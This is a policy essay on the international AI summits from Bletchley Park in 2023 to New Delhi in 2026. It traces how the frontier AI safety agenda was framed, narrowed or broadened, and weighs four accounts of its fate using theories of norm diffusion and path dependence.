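# How the frontier AI safety agenda set at Bletchley shifted at later summits

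## How Britain and the United States put frontier AI risk on the diplomatic agenda in 2023

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, companies and researchers discuss how to handle advanced artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Further summits followed in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), and another is due in Geneva in June 2027. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models posed distinct and possibly catastrophic risks, and that governments should address those risks together. Later hosts gave more of the programme to innovation, inclusion and development. Whether the Bletchley agenda survived that change depends largely on how one defines it, and it was already a compromise in 2023.

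### Frontier AI in 2023

Much of the summit's subject came from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by researchers at AI developers and policy organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. As the law firm Bristows explained in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, the paper defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose capabilities could put public safety at severe risk. An example would be a model that helped a non-expert design a new biochemical weapon.

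British officials kept the term "frontier AI" but changed its definition. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many kinds of task and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In late 2023, these were mainly the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

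This version of the definition no longer includes danger. It classes a model as frontier by its rank among other models, so the frontier moves whenever a developer builds a better one. This suited diplomacy because governments could agree on what they were discussing before they agreed on how much it worried them. But a ranking doesn't show which models are too dangerous to release. Deciding that requires a threshold, and the governments at Bletchley did not set one.

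### Why Britain wanted the subject

The UK government announced the summit in June 2023, in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met President Joe Biden at the White House. Sunak gave his fullest account of the reasons for the summit a week before it began, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), where he quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He told his audience not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts think such an extinction will never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the harm would be so great if it did, and because many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning.

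Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped organise the summit as the Prime Minister's representative, put more weight on the need to meet before the next models arrived. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He expected OpenAI and its rivals to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment had reliably produced more capable models, but nobody, including the developers, could predict which capabilities would emerge, and by default almost anyone would be able to use the models.

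Sunak was also open about the national interest. Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, presented AI safety as part of making Britain the best country in which to start and grow a technology business, and said he wanted Britain to become the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. By October he was promising that leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate, arguing that nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. Britain's bid to be the home of AI safety regulation therefore rested, for the time being, on expertise rather than new regulation.

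Frontier risk was also an unclaimed subject. PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit* described it as a knowledge gap that Britain could fill while the EU and the United States were already shaping regulation. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), made a similar point. It named two kinds of risk as the focus: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control, meaning advanced systems that escape human values and intentions. It left misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation to domestic policy and to bodies already working on them, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. Concern for the public and the wish to claim an open field both favoured this focus, and the record does not show how much each mattered.

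### What gave the two countries their standing

During the Washington visit, Sunak faced questions about why the United States should listen to a mid-sized country. According to Verdict, he answered that Britain was a global leader in AI. The claim had some basis. Clifford told MPs that the few companies able to train the largest models were all in the United States, London or China, and London's was Google DeepMind. In June 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. According to Sunak, no other government had that at the time.

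The government needed skilled people to make use of this access. It had put £100 million into an expert taskforce, chaired by Ian Hogarth, which hired researchers from universities and from the companies. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, thought this put Britain "a good bit ahead of a lot of peer countries".

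The United States had standing because most of the frontier AI companies were American, and seven of the largest had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Britain could convene a summit on frontier AI, but without Washington it would have been discussing companies based mostly in a country that was not taking part. Clifford said contact with the White House and the Commerce Department was weekly and then daily in the run-up, and he considered commerce secretary Gina Raimondo's speech at Bletchley a full endorsement of British leadership.

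As host, Britain also controlled the invitations. The UK government's official list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 foreign governments, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations and seven multilateral bodies. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only governments from sub-Saharan Africa. Half of the companies and industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to the news site UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

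The invitation to China was contested. The list included the Chinese government, Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, told PoliticsHome that China was a malign actor and a threat, and an EU official doubted that a very deep conversation was possible with a country that viewed the technology so differently. Sunak replied that no serious strategy for AI could leave out a leading AI power.

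Chinese representatives took part on the first day and, on the second, in a meeting of ministers from all the countries present. The organisers kept them out of a parallel session on safety testing, led by Sunak, which was for "like-minded" governments only. Clifford denied that this reflected any quarrel. He said that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets, and that intrusive testing required security cooperation that did not exist. From the first summit, then, a wide group of governments would describe the risk, while only a smaller group would inspect the models.

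### The Bletchley Declaration, step by step

The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the first day of the summit. The declaration begins with AI's benefits for health, education, food security, clean energy and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It then turns to risks in daily life, listing human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection, and calls all of these issues "critically important". It first addresses frontier AI in the fourth paragraph.

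The Bletchley Declaration adopts the British definition of frontier AI almost word for word, but also includes specialised ("narrow") systems that could show harmful capabilities. It traces the danger to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means the match between what a system does and what people wanted from it. The signatories say they are concerned because nobody fully understands these models' capabilities, which makes them hard to predict.

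The governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems might amplify risks such as disinformation. They also warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most significant capabilities of these models. The British government included that warning in its own announcement, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023).

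That sentence is strong for a communiqué backed by the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, but it is weaker than the language of the summit's host, Sunak, who had spoken of humanity losing control of AI completely. The agreed text has "issues of control" where the British scope paper had "loss of control", and it does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". It does include disinformation, although the British paper had assigned misinformation to other forums. Before the summit opened, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body on AI and society, told PoliticsHome that the original proposal was very much about existential risk and biosecurity, and that feedback over the summer had broadened it.

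The remaining paragraphs deal with what to do. Developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, through testing, evaluation and other measures. Governments should weigh a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and may classify risks according to national circumstances. The joint agenda on frontier risk has two parts:

- identifying AI safety risks of shared concern, and building and keeping up a shared scientific understanding of them as capabilities grow;
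- building risk-based policies in each country, which includes more transparency from developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and public sector expertise and research.

The signatories share the work in the first part but mostly carry out the second nationally, in parallel, and they state that their approaches may differ. No country promised to restrict, license or delay anything. Clifford told MPs that the Declaration was a communiqué and created no formal obligations.

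The Bletchley Declaration also included a less prominent agenda on development. Its signatories noted the importance of inclusive AI and of bridging the digital divide. They welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and close the development gap, and resolved to keep up an inclusive global dialogue. A later host who wanted a summit about development could quote the declaration in support.

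John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, saw this breadth as a defect. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), he argued that the signatories had stretched "safety" from avoiding catastrophe to securing human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals, producing an unstructured list whose value might be largely symbolic. That is a fair description of the text, but the breadth was probably part of what it took to get countries to sign. Clifford said that even the meaning of frontier AI had been contentious before the negotiations began. He said the questions still open afterwards included how far bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues, and where the global south fits into a market with few producers of AI and many users.

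The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a range of views about which risks to put first, with many participants wanting to tackle present harms and frontier risks at the same time. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners also announced an £80 million programme on AI for development, working with innovators and institutions across Africa.

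### Testing, a scientific report and two institutes

On the second day, a smaller group met, made up of ten governments, the European Union and nine AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Clifford gave two reasons why the companies' own testing was not enough. He said that private firms lack the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst biological and cyber threats. He also said that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and that it would lose more from each month of testing once it had close competitors.

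British officials described the outcome as an agreement on state-led testing before release. The text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautiously worded. In it, governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in public testing capacity, and recognise a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their own countries. This gave the leading role to governments with frontier developers in their countries, which in this group meant mainly the United States. Tests before and after deployment were to cover national security, public safety and significant societal harms. Clifford conceded that the companies could in theory withdraw the next day.

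He also said that, as a rule of thumb, governments should test a model in whatever form the public would get it. Testers could use a chatbot if that was how people would use the model. If customers could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, testers had to try that as well, and if the developer planned to publish the whole model, they needed the whole model. Britain had therefore not asked the leading companies for their model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

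Some participants wanted much more. The chair's summary lists ideas that were not adopted at Bletchley but that later summits could consider. Governments might put the voluntary commitments on a legal footing, begin tests during training runs, or presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise, at least above certain capability thresholds.

The scientific report had the wider membership, which included China. Sunak had proposed it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in mind, which assembles the scientific consensus on global warming. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the report, then called "State of the Science". He would be supported by academic writers, a small secretariat in the British science ministry and an advisory panel of experts nominated by the countries. The report was to summarise existing research and identify priorities for more, without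 recommending policy. Clifford wanted it finished within six months, before the next summit and the next generation of models. It became the International AI Safety Report, which has since had further editions.

Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew directly out of the taskforce. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government said the institute put the taskforce on a permanent footing. Mian told MPs that AISI had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that ministers had promised to maintain that level of funding to the end of the decade. Asked whether AISI was fully operational, he first said that in many ways it was, and then that it was not. It did have staff and early results, and it was negotiating access agreements with three companies.

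Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American counterpart to Britain's AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023. It already had a name and was to be part of the Commerce Department, but a week later Mian was still referring to the institution that the Americans "may create". Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025.

### Where Washington differed

Harris made that announcement at the American embassy while the delegates were meeting at Bletchley; she joined them the next day. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) agreed that the threats Sunak had described, cyberattacks on a new scale and AI-designed bioweapons, demanded global action. She argued that harm could also be "existential" for an old man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan, or for a family when biased facial recognition puts a young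 father in prison. She concluded that AI safety must cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to those facing individuals and communities.

Harris's definition of AI safety was close to that of British officials, who had also defined it as preventing all kinds of harm, to individuals as well as nations. But Britain chose to focus its two-day summit on frontier AI, while Harris would not treat frontier risks as the whole of AI safety, even for the summit.

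The two governments also disagreed about legal requirements. Two days before the summit, Biden had signed an executive order on AI. The White House, as quoted in ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, called it the most significant action any government had taken on AI safety. Harris said the order would require developers to submit the results of their safety tests to the federal government, while Britain was asking companies to do something similar voluntarily. She called the companies' voluntary commitments a first step, warned that without regulation and strong oversight some firms put profit before the public, and asked Congress to legislate. She added that Washington intended its domestic policies to serve as a model for the world, while Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation.

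Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons committee, pressed this comparison the following week. The White House was about to require every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer and to account for uses of AI in policing, asylum decisions and tenant screening. The American institute would issue technical guidance to regulators. Clark asked whether Britain was behind, and Mian answered that it was moving very quickly on safety. Clark then asked whether bias in tenant screening was also a safety issue, and Mian agreed that safety included present problems.

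Britain and the United States still agreed on frontier risk itself. Clifford found in the executive order the same two categories of risk, misuse and control, and the same belief that governments needed their own capacity to test models. But the wider reading of AI safety had a champion among the first movers from the opening day, so it did not originate with later hosts.

### The objections from outside, and the reply

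On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* also names Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had until recently chaired a government advisory board on data ethics, as a signatory.

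Critics of the Bletchley summit objected that the workers and communities most affected by AI had almost no place at the closed event. They also argued that the agenda focused on speculation about remote dangers while people were already losing jobs to algorithms or being refused fair treatment on a loan because of their postcode. They linked the two complaints, arguing that the companies building frontier systems were now seeking to shape the rules.

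Some academics took the last point further. Felipe Thomaz, who teaches marketing at Oxford, called the testing agreement a lobbying triumph for the largest developers, arguing that requiring government approval before release would keep small competitors out. However, the testing statement that governments and companies agreed to does not require such approval. His worry applies much better to the proposals that participants put off to later summits.

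The organisers defended the summit's focus and guest list. Before the event, Tech Monitor reported Clifford's argument that a summit on frontier risk should invite the companies that create it. He also argued that developers of potentially dangerous systems deserved more scrutiny, while companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate. Mian told MPs that the opposition between present and future risks had been "massively oversold". The guest list included critics of the industry, such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute. One of the opening demonstrations at Bletchley showed a biased model giving less ambitious advice when the user's words suggested a working-class background. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its summary of engagement before the summit, the government counted 24 consultation events. The AI Fringe (2023), a parallel series in London and elsewhere,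 covered subjects beyond frontier AI.

This shows that Bletchley did not ignore present harms, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about who attended. No trade union was on the list of attendees, and a workshop beforehand is a poor substitute for attending the summit. The critics who did attend were not won over either. On the second day Amba Kak, the executive director of AI Now, told ministers and chief executives that they risked entrenching the dominance of a few companies over the economy, as she recorded in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023). Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor of public management, defended the organisers. He wrote that the alternative to this summit was no summit at all, though later ones would have to broaden the conversation.

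The Declaration mentions "future international AI Safety Summits", and the British announcement named South Korea as co-host of a small virtual summit within six months and France as host of the next full one in a year. Mian believed that Britain had set many of the "tram lines" by going first. When an MP asked whether the next two events would keep to safety or become wider AI summits, Clifford began by saying "It will be for the hosts", but added that Britain had pitched them as safety summits and that both countries had accepted on that basis.

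## Four accounts of what became of the Bletchley agenda

Later hosts soon moved away from the safety summits Britain had proposed. South Korea dropped "safety" from the title, France held an AI Action Summit and India held an AI Impact Summit. Observers disagree about what these changes amounted to. Some think the frontier agenda was lost, while others think later hosts rightly corrected it. Others think it moved from the summits to less prominent venues, or that governments never shared it. Several authors hold parts of more than one view. None of them numbers their premises, but this section does so to make it easier to find the step at which each argument could fail.

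### The agenda was lost

The fullest statement of this view is a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, wrote as a member of the AI safety community who had come to Paris expecting the hosts to respect the process begun at Bletchley. Two more researchers reached a similar verdict: Campos and Touzet (2025), in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Their case runs roughly like this:

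1. Bletchley began a process with three aims: to put the science of frontier risk on a firmer footing, to give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and to build cooperation on dangers that cross borders.
2. The UN, the OECD, the G20 and others already dealt with AI's wider social and economic effects, so the summits were valuable for the subject those bodies did not cover.
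3. From Paris onwards, hosts used the summits to attract investment and prestige, and frontier risk all but vanished from the main programme.
4. No other forum of the same rank took up the three aims.
5. Therefore the agenda was lost.

Commentators are emphatic on the third premise. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussions of risk at Paris were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Campos and Touzet called the summit a successful fundraiser that sidelined both the scientists and the follow-up that companies had promised. In *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI pointed out that safety became an afterthought just as the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were warning that radically transformative AI was near. A year after Paris, in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nadesalingam extended the complaint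 to New Delhi, where he thought the series had come to resemble a high-end trade fair.

The fourth premise is much weaker, and the RUSI paper itself partly withdraws it. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want India to put Bletchley's goals back on the programme, because he thought a summit combining extreme risk with inclusion and faster development would muddle subjects that people understand better separately. He preferred dedicated channels for safety and security, staffed by technical experts, and he expected Washington to accept a narrow focus on the most advanced models more readily than broad regulation. The British and American institutes were already doing some of that work with the companies. Campos and Touzet were also encouraged by the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI and by Britain's continued spending on AISI.

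These authors mourn the loss of a public process at the level of heads of government, with both the United States and China present. That is a real loss if cooperation on frontier risk needs political leaders, but "lost" is too strong a word if experts can do most of it without them.

### Later hosts were right to correct it

Defenders of the French and Indian agendas accept most of the same facts and draw the opposite moral. The French side of the argument was on record well before the Paris summit. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, set it out for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, with sympathy and some reservations. After the summit Jovan Kurbalija, who directs DiploFoundation, an organisation that trains diplomats, defended the result in a blog post that eTrade for all republished. Put together with the case for New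 Delhi, the argument is:

1. The Bletchley framing gave priority to the misuse and loss of control of a few very capable models, and experts dispute how large and how near those dangers are.
2. Most governments worry more about missing out on AI's benefits, and about effects already visible, such as pressure on jobs and the concentration of the industry in a few firms.
3. Remedies for frontier risk tend to protect the countries and companies that already lead.
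4. An international forum should work on what most countries care about, and should not entrench the leaders.
5. Therefore later hosts were right to widen the agenda.

The French put most weight on the third premise. According to Pouget, the French government's AI commission, led by the person who later organised the Paris summit, largely dismissed the catastrophic risks as hype and suggested that this hype helped legitimise barriers to entry. Its example was an American rule that required computing infrastructure providers to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The commission saw the rule as an attempt to slow foreign AI development, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination. Pouget added that the commission seemed unimpressed by the reporting duties the US government had placed on American AI companies.

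Stanford HAI replied that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had refuted the idea that safety advocacy merely protects incumbents. But DeepSeek's success shows only that the incumbents failed to keep a capable rival out, and they may still have wanted to. A better reply is that France had a national champion of its own in Mistral, a Paris company. Pouget thought France would have to convince others that it was not promoting openness simply to help such firms. If motives are suspect on both sides, it makes more sense to ask whether the remedies shut anyone out. The Bletchley signatories agreed on no remedy strong enough to do so.

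Kurbalija relied more on the second premise. eTrade for all carried his view that Paris moved the conversation from speculative long-term risks to innovation, jobs and the public good. He pointed to the closing statement's call to avoid market concentration. He also noted that in the text countries "must" own their transition strategies, where diplomats would normally write "should". Writing about the India summit in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, Nawar described a development agenda under the banner "AI for All" and counted the endorsement of 86 countries, including the United States and China, as a major diplomatic win. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* called the move away from existential threats a "welcome shift", although its subtitle describes the summit as a missed opportunity.

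The first premise in the case for a correction is only that the frontier dangers are disputed. That is a reason to study them or give them less of the programme, but a poor reason to drop them. Pouget made a version of this point in advance. He argued that France could not simply deny the existing framing, because it had signed the earlier declarations and was subject to the EU's AI Act, which covers misuse and loss of control. He thought France needed its own way of dealing with risk.

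A new framing can also be as narrow as the one it replaces. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared manifestos from three camps: people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI, and critics of its present harms. They found that the first camp's story pushes policy towards central control and the second's towards no regulation, while some in the third come to see reform as futile. The study used only one text for each camp and none from a government, so it is limited evidence that replacing a narrow agenda may not produce a broader one.

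### The agenda moved elsewhere

The third view turns up mostly inside other arguments, often as the hopeful paragraph in a gloomy article. Its premises are these:

1. A summit lasts a few days, so its agenda matters mainly through the work it sets going.
2. Bletchley and Seoul set going a scientific report, government institutes that test models, and published safety frameworks at the companies.
3. This work continued after the summits turned to other subjects, and it still deals with misuse and loss of control.
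4. Therefore the agenda survives outside the summits.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) comes closest to a full statement, although its text treats the Paris meeting as still to come. It lists those products and credits the series with acting as a "forcing function" that pushed companies to prioritise frontier safety and governments to build their own mechanisms. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, supplied evidence for the third premise. He was angry that Paris had ignored the scientific report, but pleased that leading companies had kept writing and revising their safety commitments before the summit, including new ones from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. He also asked where Mistral's were.

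This account is appealing because it treats communiqués as texts that heads of government choose partly for appearance. Testing a model takes technical staff, access and time, and a team can do it even in a year when no minister mentions it.

The difficulty with this account is showing that the surviving work came from the summits. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, treats Bletchley as the start of a continuing effort to build consensus and rates the company commitments as Seoul's most significant result. But it also notes that those commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. If the companies would have kept such frameworks anyway, the frameworks' survival reflects the companies' own choices rather than the summits' influence.

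If the summits were a forcing function, one would also expect the effort to slacken once their pressure ended. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* recommends that the governance of advanced AI remain the core of the series, or at least one core track. That would be an odd recommendation if the institutes and reports could continue unaided. The agenda also lost much of its international character, though not its subject, when it moved to a handful of agencies and companies. Twenty-eight countries and the EU had declared the subject a common concern, but only a few governments can test frontier models.

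### The agenda was never shared

All the accounts so far assume that in 2023 governments held something in common, which they then lost, corrected or moved. Sceptics deny it:

1. Governments share an agenda only if they mean roughly the same thing by it and accept some obligation because of it.
2. The Bletchley signatories could mean quite different things, since their declaration ran from bias to catastrophe and let each country classify risks in its own way.
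3. The declaration obliged them to do nothing in particular.
4. Therefore they shared a text, and later summits exposed a disagreement that had been there all along.

France is the best evidence for this account, because it did not change its mind between the two summits. Pouget observed that it signed declarations about grave threats to humanity while playing those threats down, and that it almost caused the AI Act to fail by trying to weaken the new restrictions on powerful systems.

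Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, gives a more general version of this account. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), he reviewed a long book on global AI governance by Matthijs Maas and found the word "we" in it more than 400 times. He objected that no such "we" exists. States can control markets, infrastructure and firms, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. These actors may have little incentive to use their different powers for a common end. Chesterman also described the "whiplash" from Bletchley to the renamed institutes and the "AI Action" label two years later. The RUSI authors could quote this as evidence of loss, but on Chesterman's argument it is better evidence that the commitment was thin.

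The AI Now Institute also makes a claim about who gained from the shift. Its director, Amba Kak, criticised the Bletchley summit but also praised its testing commitments, according to AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. She later became more critical. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, she and Myers West took the prominence of military AI at Paris as a sign that the logic of an AI race had taken over, to the profit of defence contractors. After New Delhi, she dismissed the declaration as "generic voluntary promises", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Nawar had seen its many endorsements as a triumph for India, but Kak took them, above all that of the United States, which had refused to sign at Paris, as proof that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

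Kak sees the industry's interests behind a safety agenda, then a race, then a development agenda, so she should tell readers what would count as evidence against her view. Her complaint about voluntary promises suggests that a binding duty companies did not want would count. That makes her claim testable, but it is open to dispute even for Paris, where Kurbalija thought the technology giants had little to be pleased about because of what the statement said on monopolies and consumers.

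The wider sceptical case is weakest in its first premise, because few international agendas would meet that standard in their first year. According to Khaleej Times, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" because governments could build binding ones on them. A vague text may conceal disagreement or be a first step towards agreement, and judging which requires some idea of how international standards usually develop.

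### How norms spread among states

The standard account is almost three decades old. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describe a life cycle in three stages:

- Emergence. People with strong convictions, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade states. They do it largely by framing, which means naming and dramatising an issue so that others come to see it their way.
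- Cascade. Once enough states have adopted the norm, the rest follow quickly, often without pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, conformity and esteem.
- Internalisation. Hardly anyone argues about the norm any more, as with votes for women.

A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. On the evidence Finnemore and Sikkink reviewed, it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the following twenty years. Sixty states backed the campaign against landmines in May 1997, and 124 did by that December. Which states join also matters, because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states. For landmines, these were the states that made or used the weapons.

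By this measure, Bletchley was an early event. Its 28 countries are about one in seven of the UN's members, and adding every EU country still leaves the total below a third. The United States and China were both on the list, so it did include the critical states. New Delhi's 86 endorsers are well past a third, but they endorsed a different text, so they don't count toward the tipping point for the norm Britain had proposed.

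In the life cycle model, norm entrepreneurs also need an organisational platform, and the summits were an odd one. Britain built the platform and then passed it to other hosts, who had their own ideas about what it was for. The Red Cross, by contrast, kept its platform after the first Geneva Convention and spent the following decades teaching soldiers the rules and publicising violations.

Finnemore and Sikkink also report that clear, specific norms tend to do better than vague ones, and that institutions help by settling what counts as a violation. It is hard to say what would violate the Bletchley Declaration. They observe that the excuses people make for breaking a norm are evidence that it exists. The United States, for example, acknowledged the norm against landmines when it explained why it still needed them in Korea.

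Later scholars have doubted that norms advance in such an orderly way, and have studied how they weaken. *International Norm Disputes* (2023) compares six cases, including the ban on torture and the slave trade. Norms tended to survive when opponents disputed how to apply them, and to weaken when opponents rejected their core claims. A delegate who wants lighter rules for open models is disputing application, while one who calls loss of control science fiction is rejecting a core claim. In the four modern cases, opponents moved to outright rejection because they thought the international institutions' procedures were unfair. That fits the defenders of a wider agenda, who complain that the first framing left most countries out. It fits France less well, since France took part at Bletchley and was promised the next full summit.

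### Why early choices can stick

Norms work through what people think is right, but the other idea, path dependence, requires no such belief. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, distinguishes a loose sense of the term, that history matters, from a strict one. He adopts the strict sense, in which each step down a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely because switching to an alternative becomes harder.

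His illustration is an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The chance of drawing red starts at a half, then rises to two thirds after one red draw and three quarters after two. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, another draw changes the proportions by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The final mix could be almost anything, and it depends mostly on the early draws.

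The first draw from the urn matters, but people tend to forget how much is still open after it. If the first ball is red, black still has a one in four chance of ending up in the majority, and the second and third draws are nearly as influential as the first. If summits worked like the urn, Paris would have been an early draw too.

Whether they work like that depends on four conditions, which Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations that people adjust to fit the likely winner. A testing institute meets them fairly well. It is expensive to staff, its researchers improve with every model they examine, shared methods are worth more than private ones, and developers may prepare for tests they expect to face. A summit programme barely meets them, since each host can easily write a new one. On Pierson's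 argument, then, institutes should outlast communiqués. He cites a study of 58 American associations that had at some time enrolled more than one per cent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades.

But path dependence might preserve an institute's staff, laboratory and budget while ministers change its purpose. The institute's survival is therefore weaker evidence of what became of the Bletchley agenda than what its staff are testing for.

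### Four tests of durability

Between them the two theories suggest four things to look for.

The first kind of evidence is the wording of agreed texts, including whether later declarations still name frontier dangers and which verbs they use. Kurbalija noticed that the Paris signatories "noted" the voluntary safety commitments, which in diplomatic usage falls well short of endorsing them. Wording is the easiest evidence to collect, and it also takes the least effort to produce. Silence could mean that governments have fully absorbed a norm and stopped discussing it, but that reading would be generous after two years.

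Institutions and budgets come next: whether public bodies with money and skilled staff still work on misuse and loss of control, whatever their names.

The third test is whether companies and governments make sacrifices, such as a company delaying a release or a government restricting a developer it would like to favour. Without such sacrifices, one cannot tell whether they are sincere or only being polite. Governments set themselves a task of this kind at Seoul. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), they planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. An agreed threshold would have given governments something to enforce, which was missing at Bletchley.

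The last is whether other governments raise frontier risk without Britain's prompting. If they do so when Britain is neither hosting the summit nor drafting its text, the framing does not depend entirely on Britain.

Political scientists use similar measures. Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, summarise Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann's scheme for assessing a norm's robustness by its acceptance in treaties and discourse, its implementation in institutions, compliance with it, and third parties' reactions to violations. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) also finds that scholars often combine such measures. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's first three indicators closely match wording, institutions and costly conduct. Recurrence replaces third-party reactions because no text defines what would count as a violation.

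| Account | Wording in agreed texts | Institutions and budgets | Conduct that costs something | Recurrence without Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Frontier risk shrinks to a passing mention | Budgets fall, or staff turn to promoting growth | Promises lapse once hosts stop asking | Only after a shock, and largely from scratch |
| Corrected | Frontier risk is one item among many; access and jobs gain firmer language | Money follows development and present harms | Governments pay for wider access, seldom for remote dangers | When evidence makes a particular danger concrete |
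| Moved | Thin, and of little importance | Stable or growing, still testing for misuse and loss of control | Companies keep their frameworks and sometimes hold a model back | Others use the existing report, institutes and terms |
| Never shared | Broad phrases that everyone can sign | Only where governments already wanted them | Little that companies have not chosen | Each state pursues its own version of the risk |

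The wording of summit texts is the weakest evidence for choosing between these accounts, because three of them imply thin or vague texts and the fourth implies that frontier risk will become less prominent. Institutions provide better evidence of whether the agenda was lost or moved elsewhere. Actions that are difficult for governments to take are the strongest test of the sceptics' account. If several governments adopted a binding duty that companies resisted, and did so for reasons they had endorsed at Bletchley, that would be strong evidence against the claim that nothing was shared.

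The tests can show only whether the wider agenda gained the support and money its defenders would expect, not whether the correction was deserved. The RUSI authors and the defenders of Paris could agree on every cell in the table and still disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, which is a question about the technology.

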